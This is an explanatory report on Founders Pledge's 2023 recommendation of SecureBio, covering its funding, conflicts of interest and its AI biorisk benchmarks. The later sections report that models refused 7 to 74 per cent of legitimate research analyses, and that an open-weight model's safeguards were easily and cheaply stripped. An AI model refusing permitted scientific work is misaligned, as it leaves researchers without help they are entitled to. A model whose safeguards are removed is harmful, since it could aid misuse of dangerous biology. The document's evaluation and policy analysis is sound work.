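# Founders Pledge's recommendation of SecureBio and its work on AI-enabled biological risk

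## Why Founders Pledge recommended SecureBio in October 2023

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. On 31 October 2023 it recommended SecureBio, a young US nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, including those started deliberately. SecureBio has since become known for testing whether AI models could help someone start a pandemic, but in 2023 that work had barely begun. Founders Pledge published the recommendation alongside a 121-page guide to biological risk for donors, and most of the reasoning is in the guide.

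According to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has funded Founders Pledge, technology entrepreneurs pledge a percentage of their current or future liquidity (the cash they have now or will have after selling a company, for example), and Founders Pledge helps them decide where to give it. Members are free to ignore its recommendations. In 2023, members gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, and $9.2 million of that, about 30 per cent, went to organisations on the recommended list. Founders Pledge also runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), which pools donations and makes its own grants.

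### SecureBio and its strategy

SecureBio grew out of the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biochemist at the MIT Media Lab who co-founded it in 2022. Esvelt invented CRISPR-based gene drive, a technique that can spread an engineered genetic change through an entire wild population. Gene drive might help eradicate malaria, but it could also, in principle, let a single researcher alter an ecosystem. Esvelt came to think that biology would give individuals other powers on that scale.

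SecureBio was still taking shape when Founders Pledge looked at it. Ben Mueller, its chief operating officer, had joined from a financial technology company around the start of 2022, when SecureBio was little more than a strategic framework, according to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*. SoGive, which advises major donors, asked for that call in January 2024 because it had seen the Founders Pledge recommendation. SecureBio later explained that the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning project, had started in 2021 in Esvelt's research group at MIT and moved to SecureBio in phases. SecureBio's *Find out more* lists publications from 2023 on the safety of germicidal light, the detection of viruses in wastewater, and, in two papers, whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could widen access to dangerous biology.

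The framework comes from *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to obtain the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. The forecast was conditional on researchers identifying credible candidates for a new pandemic virus and publishing their findings. Esvelt wrote that science did not yet know of any such candidate.

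Much of the strategy follows from Esvelt's view of who might misuse that knowledge. Powerful states gain little from a weapon that spreads slowly and harms everyone, and other states can deter them. Extremists who want to coerce a government are harder to deter, though they at least have demands. "Zealots", his last category, want mass death for its own sake, and no threat of retaliation would deter them. He saw no option against them except to keep the means out of their reach for as long as possible and use that time to build protection. He did not think catastrophe especially likely, but he argued, as people usually do about preventing nuclear war, that even a tiny chance is intolerable.

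Delay, the first part of the strategy, means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order against known hazards before filling it. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Detect means finding outbreaks early. His main proposal here was metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without choosing in advance which organism to look for. It could therefore detect an unexpected pathogen, even one that caused few early symptoms. Defend means making society harder to infect. Because a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine, Esvelt prioritised physical barriers, including overhead lamps that emit low-wavelength ultraviolet light. According to his figures, these lamps could remove more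 than 90 per cent of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds, apparently without harming people.

### The guide for donors

Christian Ruhl, who then led research on global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, wrote the accompanying guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. It covers the risk of biological events so severe that governments and the private sector together could not control them. Drawing on interviews and spending data, Ruhl argued that the worst pandemics account for a disproportionate share of the expected harm but receive disproportionately little attention.

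The claim about harm rests on disease outbreaks being heavy-tailed, which means that very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to cancel out their size. For illustration, if one kind of pandemic is a hundred times rarer than another but kills a thousand times as many people, its expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is ten times as large. The claim about attention rests on Ruhl's finding that governments and foundations spend billions on health security, but little of it targets the extreme cases. If early money in a neglected field funds the best opportunities, a donor can do an unusual amount of good there. Ruhl called this combination of importance and neglect "a philanthropic jackpot" in *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*, a plain-language version that Founders Pledge published in February 2024.

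The argument is weakest for the most extreme pandemics. No engineered pandemic has ever brought down a civilisation, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from the historical record, and the conclusion is sensitive to that probability. Ruhl pointed out that the case for preparedness stays strong for donors who attach no special value to preventing human extinction. This answers a moral objection, but a sceptic who thinks engineered pandemics of that size are far less likely than Ruhl does would still want a better estimate.

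Ruhl offered donors rules of thumb instead of a calculation. Founders Pledge calls them impact multipliers, which are features of funding opportunities that are likely to do unusually much good. The one that most shapes its biosecurity giving is a preference for threat-agnostic work, which helps whatever the pathogen turns out to be. Ruhl's example was a choice between a vaccine for a known virus and germicidal light. An intelligent attacker can get around the vaccine by picking a different threat. Germicidal light works against many threats, including ones that do not exist yet, and fewer funders support it.

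### SecureBio against the impact multipliers

In its recommendation, *SecureBio*, Founders Pledge gave two main reasons for its choice. One was SecureBio's strong focus on the most extreme events. The other was Esvelt, whom it described as a "security-minded scientist" and a leader where bioscience, security and cryptography meet. It said several unnamed experts and policymakers had confirmed this in conversation. Its broadest claim was that SecureBio "satisfies all of the 'impact multipliers'" in the guide, though it illustrated this with only three of them.

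| Impact multiplier in the guide | SecureBio's work around 2023 | What Founders Pledge offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on worst-case scenarios, which often means engineered threats | A strategy designed for deliberate release | Its first stated reason for the recommendation |
| Prefer pathogen-agnostic and threat-agnostic approaches | Untargeted sequencing; germicidal light | A mention, with germicidal light as an example |
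| Fund work that is robust across the whole spectrum of risk, natural to extinction-level, which often means prevention before response | Detection and light cover natural and engineered outbreaks; Delay mainly covers misuse | A mention of robustness to catastrophic events |
| Use advocacy to steer society's existing resources | Esvelt's written Senate testimony and policy papers of 2022 | A wish for more advocacy |
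| Prefer near-term side benefits that can win broad political support | Possible gains against ordinary infections | Nothing specific |
| Choose work with little dual-use potential, whose defensive purpose is plain, and avoid information hazards | Esvelt's writing on the dangers of publishing certain research | A link to that writing; nothing on dual use |

SecureBio closely fits the guide's criteria on worst cases and threat-agnostic methods, which is unsurprising because the thinking of its co-founder, Esvelt, helped to shape them. The guide took its term for pandemic-proof protective equipment from him, and its list of promising things to fund (early warning by metagenomic sequencing, germicidal light, better protective equipment) overlaps heavily with his 2022 paper. This influence does not make the criteria wrong, but it makes SecureBio's close fit less informative than it would be for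 an organisation whose ideas had developed separately.

SecureBio met the advocacy criterion less clearly. Esvelt had submitted testimony to the US Senate and published proposals for a treaty against pandemic-virus identification and for liability insurance covering catastrophic research accidents. But SecureBio's daily work was mostly technical. Founders Pledge wrote that it would be "especially excited" to see more policy advocacy, which suggests it thought SecureBio met this criterion only in part.

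The recommendation does not mention side benefits, though the case for them is stronger than that omission suggests. Lamps that clean indoor air against an engineered virus would presumably also work against influenza, and a sequencing network could detect ordinary outbreaks. Work on AI misuse offers donors much less side benefit.

Information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, are the hardest item to judge. SecureBio had a good reputation in this area. SoGive recorded that Esvelt teaches laboratories how to distinguish research they should share openly from research they should not. But studying how biology could go wrong requires handling sensitive material, and an organisation's test questions become more sensitive as it gets better at measuring what an AI model could contribute to an attack. The guide advises donors to prefer work whose defensive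 purpose is obvious to outsiders. A germicidal lamp easily meets that standard, but a bank of difficult questions about dangerous biology meets it only if the people who hold it are careful, which may be one reason Founders Pledge put so much weight on Esvelt's temperament.

The claim is most defensible when applied to SecureBio's projects together. For example, testing AI models does nothing against a natural outbreak, so that work alone would not meet the criterion about the whole spectrum of risk, but SecureBio's work on detection and physical defence also covered natural outbreaks. Saying that SecureBio "satisfies" the multipliers also leaves out how far it meets each one, which is a matter of degree.

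### Two wishes and several omissions

Besides more advocacy, Founders Pledge asked donors for unrestricted funding "to help grow the team working on emerging challenges", with the misuse of large language models as its example. SecureBio could spend unrestricted money on any of its work, so donors were trusting it to share that priority. It did share it. Three months later, its staff told SoGive that extra donations would add most to its AI evaluation work, and that core funds would cover the project only until March or April 2024.

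The recommendation contains no cost-effectiveness estimate, no budget and no account of how much more money SecureBio could use well. Leaving out the estimate was reasonable, because it would have required a probability for a civilisation-threatening pandemic and a figure for how far one small nonprofit could lower it, and honest guesses at either might differ by a factor of a hundred or more. But without an estimate, a member choosing between SecureBio and another recommended biosecurity charity could compare them only by reading the descriptions.

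Founders Pledge also did not mention tests of AI models on virology. It referred only to risks where AI and biology meet, and to misuse in general terms. SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, did not come out until 2025.

The absence of SecureDNA is more surprising. SecureDNA provides free software for DNA synthesis screening, and Esvelt co-founded the foundation behind it. Screening was among his leading proposals for Delay, yet Founders Pledge chose SecureBio's AI work as its example of Delay. *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics* records that SecureDNA became an independent Swiss foundation, which probably explains the omission, since a gift to SecureBio would not go to SecureDNA. Donors could easily have missed the distinction. In the January 2024 call, SecureBio's own staff used SecureDNA's software to explain Delay.

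For DNA synthesis screening, Founders Pledge recommended a different organisation on the same day, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS was a new body whose first major project was the Common Mechanism, an international tool for screening orders. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* begins its case by noting that no country then required companies to screen orders, and that some companies did not. The reasons for choosing IBBIS resemble those for SecureBio. Founders Pledge cited interviews with experts and the record of one leader, Piers Millett, a former deputy head of the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. IBBIS had also been incubated by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, which Founders Pledge already recommended. Founders Pledge named no such sponsor for SecureBio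 and pointed instead to Esvelt.

### How much rested on Esvelt

Backing a founder is a normal way to choose among new organisations because they have little record to examine. Esvelt had supplied SecureBio's strategy, its early-warning project and much of its published work, and in February 2024 Founders Pledge still wrote that he "leads" the charity. The risk is that the staff may not share the founder's qualities, or that the organisation may move away from what made the founder impressive.

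Events since then suggest that SecureBio depended on Esvelt less than the recommendation implied, at least in the field that Founders Pledge most wanted to see grow. Mueller described the AI programme's origins in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a 2026 post announcing a change of leadership. He wrote that it began as a "bootstrapped initiative" after AI companies asked for help in understanding what their models could do in biology. Mueller met Seth Donoughe, a postdoctoral biologist in Chicago, in February 2024 and hired him to run the programme. Jasper Götting, a virologist, joined that spring and took over from Donoughe in 2026. Mueller credits these two with building the group and does not mention Esvelt. The people who did the work that Founders Pledge had hoped for therefore arrived after the recommendation, and no assessment of Esvelt could have taken their abilities into account.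 Mueller's account is a tribute to a departing colleague and may understate what others did, but it is clear about when Donoughe and Götting joined.

Founders Pledge had cited SecureBio's work on germicidal light, a physical defence, as its contribution to Defend, the third part of the strategy. This project fitted the impact multipliers more closely than any of SecureBio's others. SecureBio now states that it is "not currently pursuing any active research or work" in that area. A donor who gives today because of the 2023 text would be supporting detection and AI work, but not physical defence.

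Outside scrutiny of the reasoning was limited. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* announced that two specialists, Joshua Monrad of the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, had reviewed the guide. Founders Pledge printed their reviews in the guide, but for SecureBio in particular it cited only its own unnamed experts and policymakers.

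Snyder-Beattie also had ties to several of the parties. His employer funded SecureBio, and Open Philanthropy lists a 2023 grant of $2.25 million to Founders Pledge for general support. Esvelt had thanked him in the 2022 paper for helpful discussions. He and Millett had co-written an article on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity that Founders Pledge cited as a point in favour of IBBIS. Ruhl himself joined the same grantmaker's biosecurity staff in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. These ties are not evidence that anyone distorted their judgement, and a well-qualified reviewer without them might be hard to find in so small a field. But agreement among colleagues and funders is weaker support than agreement among unconnected people would be.

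Founders Pledge has kept its recommendation through the changes at SecureBio. In May 2026, Founders Pledge's *Explore our research* still listed SecureBio as an "Active recommendation", one of seven under biosecurity, with the original date of 31 October 2023.

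## The donations and SecureBio's other funding, 2023 to 2026

Founders Pledge Inc, the US entity of Founders Pledge, gave SecureBio $548,000 in 2023 for "general support" and $342,159 in 2024 to "fund charitable activities", a total of $890,159. These figures come from Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a profile built from US nonprofits' tax returns. The profile lists the year of each grant but not the month. Founders Pledge published its recommendation with only two months of 2023 left, so SecureBio may have received some or all of the $548,000 before the recommendation.

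The total also excludes anything members gave by other routes. Founders Pledge's donor profile *Jaan Tallinn* lists two other legal entities, a UK charity and a German nonprofit company, whose grants would not appear in the US entity's returns. Members could also give to SecureBio directly or through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor directs gifts. Vanguard Charitable, which runs such accounts, gave SecureBio $190,000 in 2024, and the entry does not identify the donor.

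### Whose money it was

Founders Pledge directs money in two main ways. Many of the grants listed in Hannah Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's Biggest Grants* are "advised grants", which donors make on Founders Pledge's recommendation and usually through its infrastructure, according to an introductory note by a colleague who reposted the piece. Others come from Founders Pledge's own funds, including the GCR Fund. The tax data do not separate the two.

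Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that SecureBio received "targeted grants from the GCR Fund". It says the work they supported included research on early detection and briefings for policymakers on engineered pandemics, but it doesn't give the amounts. The grants could account for most of the $548,000 from 2023 only if SecureBio received nearly all the money the Fund granted that year. According to Founders Pledge, the Fund granted $322,170 to all recipients in 2023, so at least $225,830 of the $548,000 came from elsewhere, provided the reporting years match. The amount from elsewhere is probably higher, because the Fund also supported other projects that year and the $548,000 is labelled "general support", which is an odd label for a targeted grant.

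The 2024 grant of $342,159 could have come entirely from the Fund, which gave away roughly $1.6 million that year, judging by Founders Pledge's published totals. But some or all of it could equally have come from members' advised grants.

A more specific candidate for 2023 is a grant of exactly $548,000 to SecureBio from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mostly on Tallinn's behalf, lists it as general support in its round for the second half of 2023. Grantable shows no separate gift from Tallinn. His money has also passed through Founders Pledge before. The fund's list names Founders Pledge as the receiving charity for his grants to another nonprofit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

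The match does not prove that the two grants are the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names SecureBio itself as the receiving charity, and Grantable's list also omits Tallinn's 2024 grant of $254,000, so the list may not cover his giving. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for two unrelated grants to share the same unusual size, year and purpose. If they are one grant, adding them together counts the money twice. The larger of the two Founders Pledge donations would also have come out of another organisation's selection process, and Founders Pledge's research may have had little to do with it.

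Grantable records $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio from eight funders in 2023 and 2024. Founders Pledge Inc supplied about 19 per cent of that total, or about 7.5 per cent without the $548,000. Grantable's total omits a $4 million award that Open Philanthropy made in November 2024. Including it lowers the two percentages to about 10 and 4.

### The larger funders

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was SecureBio's largest philanthropic backer until 2026. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so it heads Grantable's list. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,420,937 over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. The November 2024 award also covers three years, and SecureBio may spend it on any of its work (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — General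 Support*).

Most of the money Open Philanthropy earmarked for specific programmes went to detection. It gave $570,000 to a pathogen early-warning project (a figure it updated in October 2024), and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records another $3.43 million in February 2025. The grants it earmarked for AI work were far smaller. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists $37,000 for measuring how a group of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test and $18,550 for an online dashboard of AI models' results. SecureBio's AI team therefore had to cover nearly all its costs from general support or fees from AI companies.

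| Year of award | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology |
| 2023 | Aphorism Foundation | $1,160,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Founders Pledge Inc | $548,000 (possibly Tallinn's grant) | General support |
| 2024 | Founders Pledge Inc | $342,159 | Charitable activities |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process | $254,000 | General support |
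| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $4,000,000 over three years | General support |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $3,430,000 | Nucleic Acid Observatory |
| 2025 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process | $754,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz, through the same process | $927,000 | General support |

SecureBio had fewer separate sources of philanthropic money than it had funders. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also supplied $896,000 of the last award in the table. Grants for SecureDNA, the separate DNA-screening foundation, can be mistaken for SecureBio's own funding. Tallinn's $835,000 for SecureDNA in 2023 went to its Swiss foundation, but from 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named SecureBio as the receiving charity for SecureDNA's grants. Those later grants totaled $2.32 million by 2026, more than SecureBio received for its own work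 in the same three rounds.

The funding record has other gaps. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective charities to donors, says that the adviser Longview Philanthropy has made grants to SecureBio, but Longview is not in Grantable's list for 2023 and 2024. Longview may have given in another year or through another organisation.

### What the extra money bought

In a January 2024 call with SoGive, SecureBio said its AI work was its priority for new donations and cost $700,000 every six months. That paid for a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant, outside contractors and some others. Staff expected to slow this work once core funds ran out in March or April, but thought they could restart it because contractors did most of it.

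At that rate, $890,159 would pay for about seven and a half months of AI work, and the 2024 grant alone would pay for about three. This comparison only illustrates the size of the donations. No published account links them to the AI team, and the Fund's targeted grants seem to have gone to detection and policy work.

Whether larger funders would have covered the same costs depends partly on timing. Open Philanthropy's general support came seven or eight months after SecureBio expected its core funds for AI work to run out. Money was scarcer in between. Grantable records about $1.1 million in grants for 2024, down from $3.5 million for 2023. Nearly half of the 2024 total was a Good Ventures grant for early warning, and Founders Pledge Inc supplied about 60 per cent of the remaining $572,000. If that money was unrestricted and arrived in the spring, it could have kept staff who would otherwise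 have left.

There are also reasons to think SecureBio would have managed without Founders Pledge's money. It hired Seth Donoughe to run the AI programme shortly after warning SoGive about the shortage, which suggests that its managers expected to find the money. Open Philanthropy already knew the organisation well and later gave it several times what Founders Pledge had. A funder of that size can also adjust its grants to what others give, so a dollar from Founders Pledge might have reduced a later request to Open Philanthropy by nearly a dollar. The shortage was plainly over by 2025, since *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team tripled its headcount that year.

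The donations therefore most plausibly gave SecureBio some months of continuity or let it grow earlier. Without Founders Pledge, SecureBio would very probably still have existed and tested AI models. The effect also depends on what the money paid for. Of SecureBio's work, Open Philanthropy was most willing to fund early detection, so a GCR Fund grant for detection was probably the easiest to replace. Briefings for policymakers had no comparable earmarked support, so a small grant may have made more difference there.

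The recommendation could have led to funding that no list attributes to Founders Pledge. For example, it prompted SoGive's call, but the published notes do not connect the call to any gift. This unattributed funding could total anything from nothing to more than the recorded donations.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In the summer of 2026 SecureBio announced a grant of $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. This is nearly four times the total of the grants Grantable records for 2023 and 2024. According to SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning*, the money is for its detection programme, mainly to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. Some of it will go on routine costs. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well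 below that because consumables were so expensive.

The grant creates a conflict of interest because SecureBio also assesses OpenAI's models, including before release. The OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly identical boards. SecureBio's announced plan covers only the next year, and an evaluator that hopes for another grant has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. The foundation has also put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of a programme that both covers biosecurity and supports independent testing of AI models.

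SecureBio replied that its AI and detection teams have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant can be used only for detection, and it does not limit what any part of SecureBio can research, publish or say. In its published principles for model assessments, SecureBio also promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, and to refuse any engagement in which payment depends on the results. Under these principles, developers may not control its assessments organisationally or financially, and SecureBio promises to say publicly when it had too little access to a model to judge it properly.

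These rules protect well against direct interference but less well against financial dependence, because a restricted grant still benefits the whole organisation. Each dollar the OpenAI Foundation gives for detection can free a dollar of general support for something else. Separate budgets make it harder to shift money this way casually, but the people responsible for SecureBio as a whole would still notice if the $17.2 million were not renewed.

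Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, has a stricter policy. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates, although Apollo charges them market rates for the evaluations. A similar rule at SecureBio might have excluded this grant, depending on whether the rule treated the foundation and the company as one organisation. SecureBio already had a more direct financial tie to developers, since it asks some companies to cover the cost of assessing their models. In those cases, no division between teams separates the payer from the evaluator.

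SecureBio's conduct while the grant was pending is some evidence in its favour. In spring 2026 its AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that criticised the model's safeguards, and the foundation later awarded the grant. SecureBio may face more pressure to soften a report when a renewal is at stake, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a gradual change in tone.

### Where the GCR Fund's money went next

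By then the GCR Fund had turned mainly to relations between rival powers. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes the Fund's focus as "defusing great power competition", on the grounds that tension between the United States, China and Russia makes nuclear war, extreme pandemics and dangerous AI harder to prevent. One 2024 project was a $429,000 forum at the US National Academy of Sciences to coordinate unofficial diplomatic dialogues. The Fund continued to support biosecurity work, including advocacy for adding cost-effective protective equipment to national stockpiles.

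SecureBio was not among the ten grantees that shared $1,676,315 in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. The largest grant, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. Two other grants dealt directly with AI and biology. INHR received $200,000 for unofficial talks between American, Chinese and other experts on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI more broadly. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, received $150,000 for a government placement in AI and biosecurity. These two grants made up about a fifth of the year's grant money. Both were meant to improve government decisions, and neither paid for testing models or sequencing samples.

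Lack of money may partly explain SecureBio's absence, but only for part of the year. Donors put $8.25 million into the Fund in 2025, much of it late, and $7.46 million was available in early December. The Fund's strategy probably mattered more. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* says that it looks for gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors, and that it works with Coefficient Giving to bring new donors into biosecurity. SecureBio had received $7.43 million from Coefficient Giving in two awards since November 2024, so its funding was no longer an obvious gap for the Fund to fill.

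## SecureBio's tests of AI models, 2023 to 2026

When Founders Pledge recommended SecureBio, it hoped the organization's AI work would grow. That work had produced little more than two exploratory papers. Three years later, SecureBio was testing OpenAI's models before release, and the best of those models scored higher than every expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. Researchers still disagree about what such scores imply for the risk of an actual attack.

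### The first studies of chatbots

Esvelt's collaborators wrote both early papers. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Emily Soice and colleagues described an MIT classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots named candidate pathogens and suggested where to find further help. In October, Anjali Gopal and colleagues published a paper on whether releasing the weights of future models (the numbers that make up a trained model) would give many people access to pandemic agents. They studied a model whose weights anyone could download and found its safeguards easy and cheap to remove.

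Neither study had a comparison group using only a search engine, so neither could show what the chatbots added. Early sceptics thought the chatbots added nothing. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, replied that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces yourself. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) judged that research on the subject was often speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. In the first press coverage, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) had already pointed out that designing a virus on a screen is a long way from making one in a laboratory and releasing it.

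In January 2024, SecureBio staff told SoGive that AI was not yet likely to be a source of new pandemic risk, because it could not engineer drastically new threats. This did not rule out the possibility that a chatbot could help someone reproduce a known pathogen, which was closer to what the 2023 papers had examined.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with academic collaborators. The original version has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many with images. Seth Donoughe, who then ran SecureBio's AI programme, told Chow (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that in a typical question, a researcher explains what they were growing, the conditions and what went wrong, and asks for the most likely cause.

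Donoughe's reason for testing troubleshooting was that several past attempts to make biological weapons failed largely because the people involved lacked the right expertise. Models could already recite academic facts, but nobody knew whether they had the practical knowledge that scientists usually pick up from colleagues. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the questions, which people cannot easily answer by searching the web. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

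Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses several of SecureBio's tests, describes the scoring. Each question comes with four to ten statements. The model earns 1 if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all questions.

This makes the percentages look lower than the underlying knowledge. If every question had five statements and someone judged each one independently, a person who judged 74 per cent of statements correctly would score about 22 per cent on the test, and a person who judged 88 per cent correctly would score about 52 per cent. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that a score can double without the person's knowledge doubling.

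Experts answered only questions in their own specialities, could use the internet, and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts. In a 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai explained that an older model, GPT-4o, had already matched the median virologist. Developers had therefore released models with expert-level scores before anyone had measured those scores. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test, gave this as a reason for stricter assessment before release.

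A high score on the VCT shows that a model can answer hard practical questions, but not that a person using the model could carry out an attack. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evaluations of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. They considered the VCT substantially more informative than the two other benchmarks in common use, one of which resembled a science quiz. They thought that a model that fails such tests probably adds little risk, but that one that passes may still be of little use to an amateur who lacks manual skill or access to a laboratory. They concluded that existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They nonetheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions to its Claude Opus 4 model, because the tests could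 not rule out the danger.

### The later tests

SecureBio later wrote question sets for other kinds of knowledge, and in 2026 it revised the VCT. The expert figures below come from SecureBio's own comparisons, in which experts often answered only part of a test.

| Test | What it measures | Version | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | Original, 322 questions | Average of 22.1% |
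| VCT-v2 | The same | July 2026, 279 questions, of which 107 need no images | 21.1% on the 107 text questions |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | August 2025, 200 questions | Median below 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of particular concern | July 2026, 100 questions | Median below 31% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a few specialists have | February 2026, 96 open questions | Mean below 14% |

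Question-and-answer tests cannot show whether a model can complete a piece of work, so SecureBio also built agentic benchmarks, in which the model uses software to carry out a multi-step task. ABC-Bench includes writing code for a laboratory robot, and ABLE covers protein design with specialised AI tools. In ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. Mueller and Donoughe reported that in 2025 agents could use protein-design tools effectively but were inconsistent over a longer workflow. SecureBio has also run laboratory trials of some of the protocols that models wrote for ABC-Bench, and Cai said the trials validated them.

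BioTIER measures a model's safeguards rather than its ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts by 15 experts. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone. It should refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. It should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects.

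SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous prompts that a model refused ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest share answered was 75 per cent. Over three months while SecureBio was finishing the study, refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell for models from two other developers, so a single measurement can go out of date quickly.

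SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model it tested refused less than half of the dangerous prompts. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and SecureBio estimated that they were only about four months behind closed ones in capability. It concluded that strong safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" while capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. Reflection AI later reported that three open-weight models, including its own, refused more than 60 per cent. But it used its own panel of AI judges and may have tested different models, so its figures do not necessarily contradict SecureBio's.

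BioTIER may also make models look more helpful to scientists than they are. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent across 16 combinations of model and software. A short question is probably easier to recognise as harmless than a long research task full of biological data.

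### Pre-release assessments in 2026

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the assessment so that SecureBio could see what the model could do. On the original 322-question VCT, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent without refusing any questions, and SecureBio reported that it beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

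Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model. When given a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, then-unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and repeated the mistake until a scientist pointed it out. The scientists thought the model's tendency to withhold practical detail would probably limit its value to novices, but that the model might still help experienced people. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around its safeguards.

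The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54 per cent on the VCT when SecureBio ran it without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a version without trained refusals, which SecureBio's experts found meaningfully helpful on dual-use work, though it still needed human judgement. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. SecureBio then ran BioTIER, and the model answered 99 per cent of safe prompts and refused 66 per cent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts.

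OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports SecureBio's results for the model. With OpenAI's safeguard classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 per cent on the VCT and 57.7 per cent on VCT-v2, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either test. These figures exclude any questions the model refused. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Biology, at 61.6 per cent against 67.6 per cent, and about the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

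Differences between scores in separate reports are not a reliable measure of progress. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance on ReproBAIT, but OpenAI's card for the later model lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 69 per cent on a set of six tasks. The choice of tasks, the surrounding software and the treatment of refusals can all change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

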